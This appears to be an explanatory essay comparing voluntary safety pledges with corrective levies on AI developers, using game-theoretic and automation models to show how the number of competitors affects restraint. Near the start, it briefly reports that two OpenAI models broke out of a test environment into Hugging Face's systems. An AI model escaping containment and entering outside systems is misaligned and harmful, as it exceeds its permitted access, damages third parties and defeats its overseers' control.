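# Voluntary commitments and levies on AI developers: which restrains more, and how competition changes the answer

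## What are voluntary commitments and levies, and what are they meant to correct?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence can promise to restrain themselves, or a government can charge them for the harm they cause. A voluntary commitment, also called a pledge or an undertaking, is a restraint that a company adopts, alone or with others, without being legally required to. A levy is a compulsory charge on each unit of some activity, such as the computing power a developer uses or the tasks its customers automate. Governments have used both against pollution for decades.

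Voluntary commitments and levies are both meant to counter the competitive pressure on AI developers not to slow down alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the largest developers signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted by the newsletter thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. As Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken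 out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers must each decide whether to delay their next model for safety work. If both delay, each earns 10. If neither delays, each earns 6, because accidents and hurried spending reduce profit. If only one delays, it earns 3 and the other earns 12. Each developer earns more by not delaying, whatever the other does (12 rather than 10, or 6 rather than 3), so neither delays and both earn 6. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. The joint optimum, the pair of choices with the highest combined profit, is for both to delay.

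A promise to delay doesn't remove the temptation to press on, because breaking it still raises a company's payoff from 10 to 12. A levy of 4 on pressing on cuts the payoffs for doing so from 12 to 8 and from 6 to 2, which makes delay the better choice whatever the other company does. Both companies then delay, so the treasury collects nothing. This works only if the levy applies to both. Axios reports that American developers and officials fear a slowdown would hand the lead to China, and neither a US levy nor a pledge among US companies would restrain an outside firm such as a Chinese rival.

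### The harms at issue

The two companies' combined profit leaves out the effects on everyone else. An external cost is harm from a company's activity that falls on others and is missing from its own accounts. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could add this cost to the company's accounts. A corrective levy, or Pigouvian tax, does this by setting the charge per unit equal to the external cost of one more unit. If an extra hour of computing costs the neighbours $2, the levy is $2 an hour. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data-centre electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations a company runs as things a government could charge for. It also mentions a tax on tokens, the chunks of text that AI models produce.

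Places that host data centres bear the external cost that is easiest to measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of the utility AEP Ohio, which told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Some of the cost comes from forecasts that turn out too high. Utilities build for the demand they expect, and if data centres use less, regulators may let the utilities recover the money from other customers. Ohio's utilities commission responded by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not.

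Lost jobs are harder to classify. Faivre and Cen hold that replacing workers is not in itself an external cost, though its wider effects on public budgets and spending can be. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the spending effect among companies that use AI rather than develop it. With the paper's illustrative values and a wage of $100, AI does the task for $30, so the employer saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or benefits and is left $70 poorer. Half of that $70 would have been spent on the same industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that automated loses $3.50 and its nine rivals lose the other $31.50.

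Catastrophic accidents are the largest harm on the list and the hardest to price. Faivre and Cen include loss of control over AI systems and severe misuse, such as making biological weapons. The developer keeps the gains from building the system, while everybody bears the risk, including later generations. The Hugging Face break-in was a much smaller accident, but it had an outside victim. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), a response to reports of this kind, warned that much digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably stop models from going rogue. A corrective levy needs a figure for how much one more month of faster development adds to the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has a credible one, whereas utilities already meter electricity.

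### How sellers compete

The size of the problem also depends on market structure, meaning how many sellers there are, how they compete and how easily others can enter. Suppose a unit of some AI service costs $40 to supply, including the return investors need, and buyers take 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. The number of units sold then varies widely with market structure.

| Market | Units sold | Price | Profit above cost |
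|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | 30 | $70 | $900 |
| Two sellers choosing quantities (Cournot) | 40 | $60 | $800 |
| Two sellers of an identical product competing on price (Bertrand) | 60 | $40 | $0 |
| Many sellers | 60 | $40 | $0 |

The last column is rent, profit above what a company needs to stay in business. A single seller earns the most rent, by holding output at 30. In a Cournot market, each company chooses how much to put on sale, and the price settles where buyers take it all. Developers with a fixed stock of chips are in roughly that position. With two sellers, each sells 20 units, and neither can earn more while the other sells 20. In a Bertrand market, each company sets a price and buyers go to the cheapest, so either seller can undercut any price above $40 and take every customer. Two sellers are enough to eliminate the rent. With many sellers, no single company can move the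 price.

AI systems are not identical, so developers can still make some profit when they compete on price. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. In this setup, sharing the market lowers each developer's return from extra capability and makes both more sensitive to energy costs.

Suppose each unit in the table also does $20 of harm to outsiders. Its full cost is then $60, and the best output for society is 40. A crowded market produces 20 units too many, and a $20 levy would correct this. The single seller already produces too little, and the same levy would cut its output further, to 20. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly finds that the best mix of taxes for sharing AI's gains with workers can differ between monopoly and competition, even at the same level of AI productivity.

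The table has no row for a race for a prize, because the reward depends much more on who arrives first than on how many units anyone sells. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot and held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and did not prevent a race.

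### Three kinds of commitment

Anthropic's 2022 decision applied to one product. The company later turned the idea into a standing rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging not to release models above certain capability levels until its safety measures were strong enough. A company can adopt such a policy quickly and without anyone's consent, but it can also change it quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI developers write their own commitments, judge their own compliance and revise the terms alone, and that no institution can compel them to delay a release. The last point was already too strong by July. Nolan reports that Anthropic had by then suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

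A joint pledge binds several companies to the same restraint, so it could in principle solve the prisoner's dilemma. Companies can make such pledges through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that such a body can hold its members to a rule, but not developers that stay out or people who run freely downloadable models on their own machines. Competition law is a further obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter developers even from plainly useful cooperation. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes that safety cooperation should not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition. Sharing test results can meet that condition, but a pledge to slow down affects output almost by definition.

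The remaining kind is a pledge that companies negotiate with a government that could legislate instead. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, cite an inventory of more than 300 such environmental agreements. The government usually promises not to introduce a new law or tax unless the industry misses its target. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, by Barth, Brau and colleagues, concludes that this threat is crucial to getting an ambitious target. It also warns that industry can more easily win over regulators who negotiate in private. AI developers made commitments of this kind to the White House in 2023 and again in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. A president cannot pass a law alone, though, so the threat behind these commitments depends on Congress.

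### Two senses of "binding"

Some negotiated pledges have legal force and others don't. In one sample that Börkey and Lévêque reproduce, 90% of Dutch environmental agreements were legally binding, compared with 2% of German ones. "Binding" can also mean that a restraint makes a company act differently than it otherwise would have.

Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, distinguishes compliance with a treaty from its effectiveness, since a state can comply fully with a rule that has no effect on its conduct. His example is the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that measured emission cuts against 1990 levels. Russia had already made large reductions by the time it ratified, because its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy.

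Even a legally binding tax can fail to restrain firms. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax on capital income does not change how much firms automate. If the government takes 30% of profit, the level of automation that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A charge on each automated task does change the firm's choice, because it raises the cost of automating another task.

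Meyer also argues that a rule can improve what states do even if they often break it. Promises without legal force can work in a similar way. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and safety. No law required it to. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The report also cites an outside estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

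A practice can also spread without enforcement. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes an essay in which Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible where a few companies compete for the same researchers.

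### Three tests

Comparing a promise with a levy means asking how much each changes behaviour, who keeps the money, and what happens to welfare. Welfare is the total gain to buyers, companies and the treasury, minus the external cost. The company that pays a levy may pass the cost on, and economists use the term incidence to describe who finally bears it. Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective levy often works by raising prices for buyers, which reduces demand.

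The crowded market from the table, with its $20 of harm per unit, illustrates all three tests. Without a pledge or levy, the companies sell 60 units at $40. Buyers gain $1,800, the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay. Outsiders lose $1,200, so welfare is $600. If every company joins and keeps a pledge to cut total sales to 40 units, the price rises to $60. Buyers' gain falls to $800, the companies earn $800, outsiders' loss falls to $800, and welfare rises to $800. A $20 levy produces the same price, output and welfare, but the $800 goes to the treasury instead of the companies.

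Under the pledge, that $800 is scarcity rent, the extra profit companies earn when they hold down output and the price rises. This profit also makes the pledge fragile, because any company that quietly sells one more unit collects about $60 for something that costs it $40. Under the levy, the same unit costs $60 to sell, so the company gains nothing by selling it.

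## How does the number of competitors change a company's own reason for restraint?

A company has its own reason to hold back when some of the harm it causes reduces its own profit. If an AI developer rushes out a system that causes an accident, customers may trust every developer's products less, and governments may tighten the rules for all of them. Other losses fall on people with no stake in the industry, such as the owners of systems that the accident damages.

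One more unit of activity does harm *a* to the industry and harm *b* to outsiders. If *N* equal companies split the industry's harm evenly, the company responsible bears only *a*/*N*. It has no financial reason to consider the rest of *a*, which falls on its rivals, or any of *b*. A corrective levy has to cover both, so the right rate is *a*(1 − 1/*N*) + *b*.

Suppose *a* is $30 and *b* is $20. A single company already counts the whole $30, so the levy only needs to be $20. With four companies, each counts $7.50 and the levy has to be $42.50. With ten, each counts $3 and the levy has to be $47.

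The companies could also form a pact, a joint pledge to do whatever gives them the highest combined profit. If all of them join and keep it, they count the full $30 between them, as they would if they merged into one company. Neither a pact nor a merger makes them count the $20, because outsiders' losses don't reduce any company's profit. Concentration and pacts can therefore deal with *a* but never with *b*. Managers may still care about outsiders for their own reasons, but having fewer rivals or more signatories doesn't give them a financial reason to.

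The formula assumes that companies have equal market shares, but real shares differ. A company with 60% of the market would bear roughly 60% of *a*, so its levy should be $32, while a company with 10% should pay $47, and no single rate is right for both. The company that caused an accident may also take more of the blame than its market share implies, which gives it more reason to be careful than *a*/*N* suggests.

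The formula also assumes that no company can raise the price by selling less. The two Cournot sellers in the earlier table together already sold 40 units, the best amount for society when each unit did $20 of harm to outsiders. Charging them $20 per unit would cut their combined sales to about 27.

### A model of companies that automate

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, models companies that use AI. In this model, *a* consists of lost sales. Each company has the same number of tasks and chooses what share to automate. Automating a task saves the company *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI, and costs the industry *ℓ* in sales. The companies sell the same thing at a competitive price, so each of the *N* companies loses an equal share, *ℓ*/*N*.

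Some tasks are easier to hand over than others, so the model sets the cost of integrating one more task at *k* times the share of tasks the company has already automated. A company stops automating when this cost equals the saving minus its own part of the lost sales, which gives an equilibrium rate of (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If the companies maximised their combined profit, they would count all the lost sales and stop at the joint optimum, (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The equilibrium rate is higher than the joint optimum by *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

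A levy on each automated task works like a cut in the saving from automating it. The equilibrium rate falls to the joint optimum when the levy is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). This is the general formula with *a* = *ℓ* and *b* = 0.

The paper's example sets the wage and *k* at 1, *s* at 0.70 and *ℓ* at 0.35. At a wage of $100, these values give the $70 saving and $35 of lost sales used earlier. The joint optimum is to automate 35% of all tasks, however many companies there are.

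| Companies | Share automated in equilibrium | Levy needed (wage = 1) | Levy needed (wage = $100) | Profit gained per task without a levy (wage = $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | $0 | $6.13 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.175 | $17.50 | $4.59 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.233 | $23.33 | $3.40 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | $30 | $1.63 |

The last column compares each company's profit with what it would earn if nobody automated, averaged over all its tasks. Seven companies automate nearly twice as much as one would, but gain about a quarter as much. Workers' total income falls by 45.5%, compared with 24.5% at the joint optimum.

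The first few rivals create most of the gap, which can't exceed 0.35 however many companies compete. A second company opens half of that maximum and a third brings it to two thirds, while going from seven companies to seventy adds less than 0.05. In an industry with a handful of leading companies, one more or one fewer makes a modest difference unless only one company remains.

Each company's best choice in this model doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Rivals' automation reduces its sales but doesn't change what it gains by automating one more task. In the seven-company case, a company that knew all its rivals would hold back would still automate 65% of its tasks. An unenforced pledge therefore changes nothing, at least when the companies choose only once and nobody can punish a company that breaks the pledge.

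The conflict between each company's interest and their joint interest is greatest when AI is barely cheaper than people and costs nothing to integrate. Suppose AI does a $100 task for $90, and automating the task still leads to $35 in lost sales, split evenly among the companies. Together, the companies do best if they automate nothing. With three companies, each would lose $11.67 in sales to save $10 on a task, so none automates. With four, each would lose only $8.75, so all of them automate everything, and each ends up $25 per task worse off than if none had.

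### Counting the workers as well

HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* reports that a monopolist automates at close to the efficient level. This is true only if "efficient" means best for the companies' combined profit. The displaced worker in the example loses $70 of income, and no company bears that loss, with or without rivals. In the general formula, that loss is part of *b*.

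Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let a planner give some weight to workers' income. If a dollar lost by a worker counts a quarter as much as a dollar lost by an owner, *b* is $17.50 and the best share of tasks to automate falls from 35% to 17.5%. A single company would then need a levy of $17.50, and seven companies a levy of $47.50. If the worker's dollar counts at least half as much as the owner's, the best share is zero. Without a levy, a monopolist would still automate 35% of tasks in either case.

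### When only some companies join

If *M* of the *N* companies form a pact, together they take into account *M*/*N* of the lost sales. Each member automates at a rate of (*s* − *Mℓ*/*N*)/*k*, which is *ℓ*(1 − *M*/*N*)/*k* above the joint optimum. Only a pact of all *N* companies eliminates this excess. If five of the seven companies in the example join, they cut their rate from 65% to 45%, and the other two stay at 65%.

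A member gains $3.63 per task compared with no automation, while each of the two companies outside the pact gains $6.63, more than the $6.13 it would get if everyone joined. Under the same formulas, one of the five members could raise its gain to $4.63 by leaving, even though the remaining four would then restrain themselves less. A member of a four-company pact would also gain by leaving. Departures stop at three members, because each then gains about $2.13 whether it stays or leaves. A pact of three lowers the average rate only from 65% to about 61%. This calculation favors pacts, because it assumes that companies keep their word while they are members.

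Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give further reasons to doubt that a complete pact would form. Rivals can't see how much of its work a company has automated. Each company's share of the damage is too small to justify negotiating over, though the total damage is large. Automation is also expensive to undo, so a punishment would come too late to reverse it. The argument about small shares fits an industry of thousands of companies much better than one with a few leading developers. A levy has an advantage on visibility, since a tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals can't see.

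Giving workers a stake in the company would restrain companies only slightly. Suppose all seven companies gave their entire profit to their workers, who spent half of it on the industry's products. Each company would then lose more when demand fell, but the equilibrium rate would drop only from 65% to about 61%, because most of the lost sales would still fall on rivals. No company would do this voluntarily, because for each dollar it shared, 50 cents would return to the industry and only about seven cents to the company itself.

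### Better AI and new entrants

The effect of better AI depends on whether it is cheaper or more productive. Cheaper AI raises the equilibrium automation rate and the joint optimum by the same amount. If the cost of an automated task fell from $30 to $20, seven companies would automate 75% of tasks and the joint optimum would be 45%, so the gap would still be 30 percentage points.

More productive AI widens the gap between the equilibrium automation rate and the joint optimum. A company that gets more output from each automated task can win sales from its rivals, which gives it another reason to automate. When all the companies automate more, their market shares end up where they started. Suppose each of the seven companies has work for one person, AI produces 10% more per task than a person would, and spending from sources other than the industry's workers comes to ten times the wage. The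 equilibrium rate then rises to about 78%. The joint optimum stays at 35%, and the levy needed to reach it rises from $30 to about $45. How much the gap widens depends on how much spending there is to compete for.

Higher output also lowers prices, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their money-based measure understates what buyers gain from this. More productive AI widens the gap between what companies choose and what would maximise their combined profit, but people don't necessarily end up poorer as a result.

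Even if new companies enter until profits are gone, this usually doesn't correct the problem, because each entrant reduces the share of the lost sales that any one company bears, so the gap grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas solved the model for a range of values and found that in over 94% of cases, entry took the number of companies past the point where automation starts. If integration costs nothing, however, a newcomer may stay out because its arrival would set off full automation and eliminate its own profit. Nobody automates in that case, but buyers have fewer sellers to choose from.

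Falling wages don't close the gap either, unless they fall to $30, where a person would cost no more than the AI. If automation pushed the wage from $100 to $80, AI would save $50 on a task and the lost sales would be $28. The gap for seven companies would shrink from 30 points to 24, but each would still bear only a seventh of the lost sales.

The paper's most disputed claim is that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, wouldn't change how much companies automate. The basic-income advocate Scott Santens, in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, accepts the model's core idea but rejects this conclusion. The result depends on everyone receiving the payment, employed or not, so each lost job reduces spending in the industry by as much as before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the result doesn't apply to every design. Support that replaces lost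 wages would make a difference in their model. If displaced workers recovered 65% of their wage instead of 30%, *ℓ* and the levy would both halve.

### Does automation really reduce spending?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume the loss of demand, *ℓ*, and don't estimate it. The model's results depend on *ℓ*, which in turn depends on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the gap disappears. If they move to better-paid work, automation raises spending and *ℓ* turns negative. For example, if they earn 20% more in their new jobs, each automated task adds $10 to the industry's sales, but in an industry of seven companies, the one that automates the task receives only a seventh of that. The companies would then automate about 71% of tasks, although 80% would maximise their combined profit. A subsidy of about $8.60 a task would correct this.

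Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because people laid off in the past suffered large and lasting cuts in earnings. That evidence covers only the people who were laid off, and spending in an industry also depends on whether the same technology creates income for others.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which companies can grow, whereas the Falk and Tsoukalas model gives each company a fixed number of tasks. In the simulation, the rise in unemployment depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8, because companies expand and put AI into new positions. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case. Elasticities of 4 and 8 are more plausible for one company, which can win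 customers from rivals, than for a whole industry. The simulation therefore gives a reason to expect a smaller *ℓ* where cheaper output brings in many more buyers, but little reason to expect *ℓ* to vanish everywhere.

The model in Bayraktar's *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) lets wages, savings and investment adjust across the whole economy. In it, automation lowers total consumption when it hits low-skilled workers hard, makes it harder for them to move into skilled work, wears out existing equipment faster and enriches only a few owners. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. Assuming that automation instead makes it easier to move into skilled work is enough by itself to raise consumption substantially. Bayraktar uses US data and places the American economy near the boundary between the two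 outcomes. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they leave it uncertain whether automation raises or lowers demand.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) checks whether the levy changes if workers also lose skills as companies automate. In one version, automation makes it harder for all displaced workers in the industry to find new jobs. With ten companies, each has a tenth of the influence on that difficulty, but the difficulty affects every company's displaced workers. In the other version, a company's automation erodes only its own workers' skills, so it has full influence over a tenth of the displaced workers. The two effects on spending are equal, so the equilibrium rate, the joint optimum and the levy stay the same. The levy formula still requires damage to workers' prospects, but it doesn't depend on how that damage arises.

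A deeper problem with treating *ℓ* as a loss to society is that the basic model includes the companies' loss but omits the buyers' gain. In that model, AI does each task exactly as well as a person, so the industry produces as much as before. When spending falls, prices fall, and the companies' lost revenue becomes cheaper goods for the remaining buyers. The model's levy therefore maximises the companies' combined profit, which need not be best for society. The case for the levy is stronger if falling demand also leaves people and equipment idle, or if one gives weight to the displaced workers' own losses.

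### Restraint that sustains itself

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that pledges must fail. In its model, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's, workers' wages support the companies' own sales. The difference is that a company that keeps its team and gives it AI tools earns more from each extra dollar of demand than a company that automates, because people can customise and check the work. Keeping the team is therefore more profitable than automating when the market is large, as it is when most companies keep their teams.

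In an invented example, each company has a payroll of $100 and could save $50 of it by automating. Workers spend half their wages locally, and other customers bring in $90 per company. Keeping the team earns a company an extra 40 cents for every dollar of demand. If all companies keep their teams, demand is $140 per company and keeping the team earns an extra $56, which is more than the $50 saved by automating. If all companies automate, demand is $115 and keeping the team earns only $46 extra. Both outcomes are equilibria. The tipping point is 40%. If more companies than that keep their teams, the others do best to keep theirs too.

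A credible pledge can work in such a market without a penalty, because it only has to convince enough companies that the others will keep their teams. But Banerjee and Wang show that if companies can reorganise only occasionally, and expect others to automate in the meantime, they may automate even from a starting point above the threshold. The best policy in their model combines a levy or subsidy, to correct for effects that companies ignore, with temporary support to move the market out of the bad equilibrium.

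The self-sustaining outcome is also fragile. If better AI cut the advantage of keeping the team from 40 cents to 35, a company would earn an extra $49 by automating even if all the others kept their teams, so every company would automate. Similarly, in Banerjee and Wang's illustration, companies keep their teams when AI needs a lot of supervision, both outcomes are possible when it needs little, and all of them automate when it needs even less. They treat the Falk and Tsoukalas result as the case in which wages affect demand too weakly to change companies' decisions. If wages fall when companies automate, the range in which both outcomes are possible is narrower.

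Banerjee and Wang assume that every company is too small to affect the market, so their model can't show how much a second or third rival matters. It does show that whether a pledge can hold depends not just on the number of competitors, but also on whether a company that expects its rivals to hold back still wants to press on.

### From companies that use AI to companies that develop it

The same calculation of shares applies to any harm that AI developers have in common, such as lost trust after an accident. If there were four equal developers, each would take into account a quarter of that harm, and a pact of three would take into account three quarters. The values for *s*, *ℓ* and *k* do not apply, because they describe the cost of replacing workers.

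When companies automate, part of the resulting loss in spending falls on their own industry. An AI developer sells to many industries, and its customers' lost sales barely affect it unless those customers buy less AI as a result. Most of *ℓ* therefore becomes part of *b* for the developer. Even a developer with no rivals would have little reason to take this loss into account, so the monopolist's restraint in the Falk and Tsoukalas model doesn't imply that a monopoly AI developer would restrain itself.

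Developers may also respond to each other more than the companies in that model do. If a rival releases a better system, customers can switch to it, so a developer's reason to hurry probably depends on what its rivals are doing. This could make a pledge easier to sustain, as in Banerjee and Wang's model, if developers prefer to wait when the others wait. It would help much less if they would rather use that time to get ahead. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement described pressure not to slow down alone, which fits both situations.

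For the largest accidents, the number of competitors hardly matters, because companies can't lose more than they are worth. Suppose the whole industry is worth $5 trillion and an accident would do $50 trillion of damage. Even if every developer joined a pact, together they would count only a tenth of the harm when deciding how much risk to take, while one of four equal developers acting alone would count a fortieth.

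## What makes a company keep a voluntary commitment that costs it money?

By April 2026 Anthropic had given up its guarantee about the safety of new model releases. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas argues that a developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. A company will keep a costly promise for longer if breaking it would hurt the company even more. Its rivals might abandon their own restraint, it might have to pay a penalty it had accepted in advance, or the government might pass a law it had been holding back.

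### Dealing with the same rivals again and again

The companies in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's automation model choose only once, so none of them can lose anything later by breaking a pact. Real companies usually face the same rivals for years. The derivation below extends the model to that case, which the paper discusses only briefly and without equations.

Suppose all *N* companies agree to automate at the jointly optimal rate, and that if anyone cheats, everyone will permanently return to the rate each would choose alone, which is higher by *d* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

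If one company breaks the pact while its rivals keep to it, its profit is highest at the automation rate it would choose alone. Integration costs rise with the square of the automation rate, so moving from the pact's rate to this higher rate earns the company an extra *kd*²/2 per task each year. After the pact collapses, every company automates at the higher rate. Their combined profit is highest at the joint optimum and falls equally steeply on either side, so each company loses *kd*²/2 per task each year compared with the pact. One year's gain from cheating therefore equals the loss in each later year.

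The discount factor, *δ*, is what a dollar next year is worth to the company today. It is lower when interest rates are high or when the company doubts that the market will look the same in a year. A loss of one dollar in every future year is worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. The company keeps the pact if this is at least one dollar, so *δ* must be at least 1/2. The number of companies does not affect this threshold, because extra rivals raise the gain from cheating and the loss from collapse in the same proportion.

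In the seven-company example with a $100 wage, each company earns $6.13 per task under the pact. A company that breaks the pact earns $10.63 per task for one year and $1.63 per task in each later year, so it gains $4.50 per task once and then loses $4.50 per task every year. With two companies, the one-time gain and the yearly loss are both $1.53 per task.

If rivals take *m* years to notice, the cheater collects the gain *m* times before the losses start. Measured in units of one year's gain, the gains are worth (1 − *δ*^*m*)/(1 − *δ*) and the losses *δ*^*m*/(1 − *δ*), so the pact holds if *δ*^*m* is at least 1/2. At an interest rate of 10%, *δ* is about 0.91 and the pact holds even if cheating stays hidden for seven years. If there is also a one-in-five chance each year that a new technology upends the market, *δ* falls to 0.73 and the pact holds only if rivals notice within two years.

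The number of companies matters more in other markets. The next table adds two pacts in the earlier market with a $40 unit cost, both of which hold total sales at 30, the amount a single seller would choose. It shows the lowest discount factor at which each pact holds if rivals notice cheating after a year.

| Companies | Pact to limit automation | Pact among sellers choosing quantities | Pact among sellers competing on price |
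|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In a price pact among ten sellers, one that undercuts the agreed price takes every customer for a year, so its share of the pact's profit rises from a tenth to all of it. A pledge among AI developers to slow down is probably more like the price pact than the automation pact, because customers can switch quickly to whoever releases a better model.

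Better AI can also break a pact by raising what a company saves when it cheats. If integration costs nothing, and each of four companies could save $10 a task at the cost of $35 in sales lost across all four, a company gains only $1.25 a task by cheating for a year and loses $25 a year once the pact collapses. Almost any discount factor is then high enough to sustain the pact. If the saving rises to $30, cheating gains the company $21.25 and collapse costs it only $5 a year, so the discount factor has to be at least 0.81.

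Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas object to pacts because choices can be hidden and investments can't be reversed, and both objections apply to repeated dealing too. In the derivation, hidden choices lengthen *m*. One cheater among seven companies costs each rival $1.50 in sales per task, but one among seventy costs each rival 17 cents, which they could easily mistake for a slow month. The number of companies therefore matters after all, because cheating is harder to detect when there are more of them. AI developers can see each other's releases but not each other's training runs, so they could police a pledge about releases more easily than one about research.

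Rivals punish a company that breaks the pact by automating more themselves. This doesn't require the cheater to undo anything, so irreversible investment matters less than it seems. But if the rivals can't reverse their own investment either, a false alarm about cheating ends the pact for good. If they can reverse it, every company would earn more by forgiving the cheater and restarting the pact, and a cheater that expects forgiveness has less to fear.

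None of this helps if a developer could end the competition by breaking its commitment once. If it expects the winner to need nobody's cooperation afterwards, it has no future dealings to protect.

### Pledges with a penalty attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two AI developers that can attach a penalty to their pledge. The race takes 100 steps of careful work. A careful developer pays 1 per step for safety, while a reckless one pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast. At each step the two split an income of 4 from interim products in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins 10,000, which they split if they tie. A reckless winner risks a disaster in which it loses everything.

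If that risk is 50%, these are a developer's average earnings per step:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is reckless | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't arise at every level of risk. With these speeds, two reckless developers earn more than two careful ones whenever the risk is below about 33%, because they reach the prize sooner. At a risk of 20%, for example, the reckless developers earn 61.6 each. Above about 78%, caution spreads by itself, because developers in the simulation copy whoever is doing well. Between those levels, both developers would gain from caution but drift into recklessness. Han and colleagues report that when more developers join the race, the range where caution spreads by itself disappears.

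Han and colleagues first test a rule that punishes every reckless developer, whether or not it made a promise. The penalty cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If a careful rival gives up 0.3 of its own speed to impose the penalty, caution spreads, even in much of the low-risk range where both developers would earn more by taking chances. They call this over-regulation. If the rival must give up a full unit of speed, it stops, and the offender still wins at half speed. Recklessness then persists in much of the middle range of risk, where the developers most need the penalty.

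They then let developers choose whether to sign a pledge, which takes effect only if both sign. Developers can punish only signatories that break it. A developer that signs can keep its word and punish a rival that cheats, keep its word without punishing, or cheat. One that refuses can be either reckless or careful. Developers that sign in good faith become reckless when their rival refuses.

The pledge works because signatories act recklessly toward developers that refuse to sign. At a 50% risk, two signatories earn 51 each, minus any cost of signing, while a developer that refuses earns 38.5 against a reckless rival, so signing is the better choice. At a 20% risk, developers earn 61.6 each by refusing, so they refuse and nobody punishes them. In the simulations, open recklessness dominates at low risk, signatories that punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the middle range of risk,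 and developers that are careful without signing dominate above that. Cheats survive where punishing them is expensive. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. Halving its penalty reduces over-regulation but leaves more recklessness in the middle range.

The case for letting developers refuse a commitment depends on whether losses to outsiders count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own earnings, which is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses worth ten times the prize, a reckless race would be better than a careful one only at risks below about 3%. Between 3% and 33%, the freedom to refuse would then let developers race recklessly when a careful race would be better overall.

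The model also assumes that companies that cheat get caught. If a penalty leaves an offender with nothing, a company gains nothing by being reckless against a careful rival once the chance of getting caught passes about a third, since two thirds of 76.2 is roughly 51. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a version of the race in which the government licenses private regulators to catch offenders and requires every AI company to hire one. The regulator can spend money on good testing methods or save the money and catch nobody, and companies see which it has done before they decide how careful to be.

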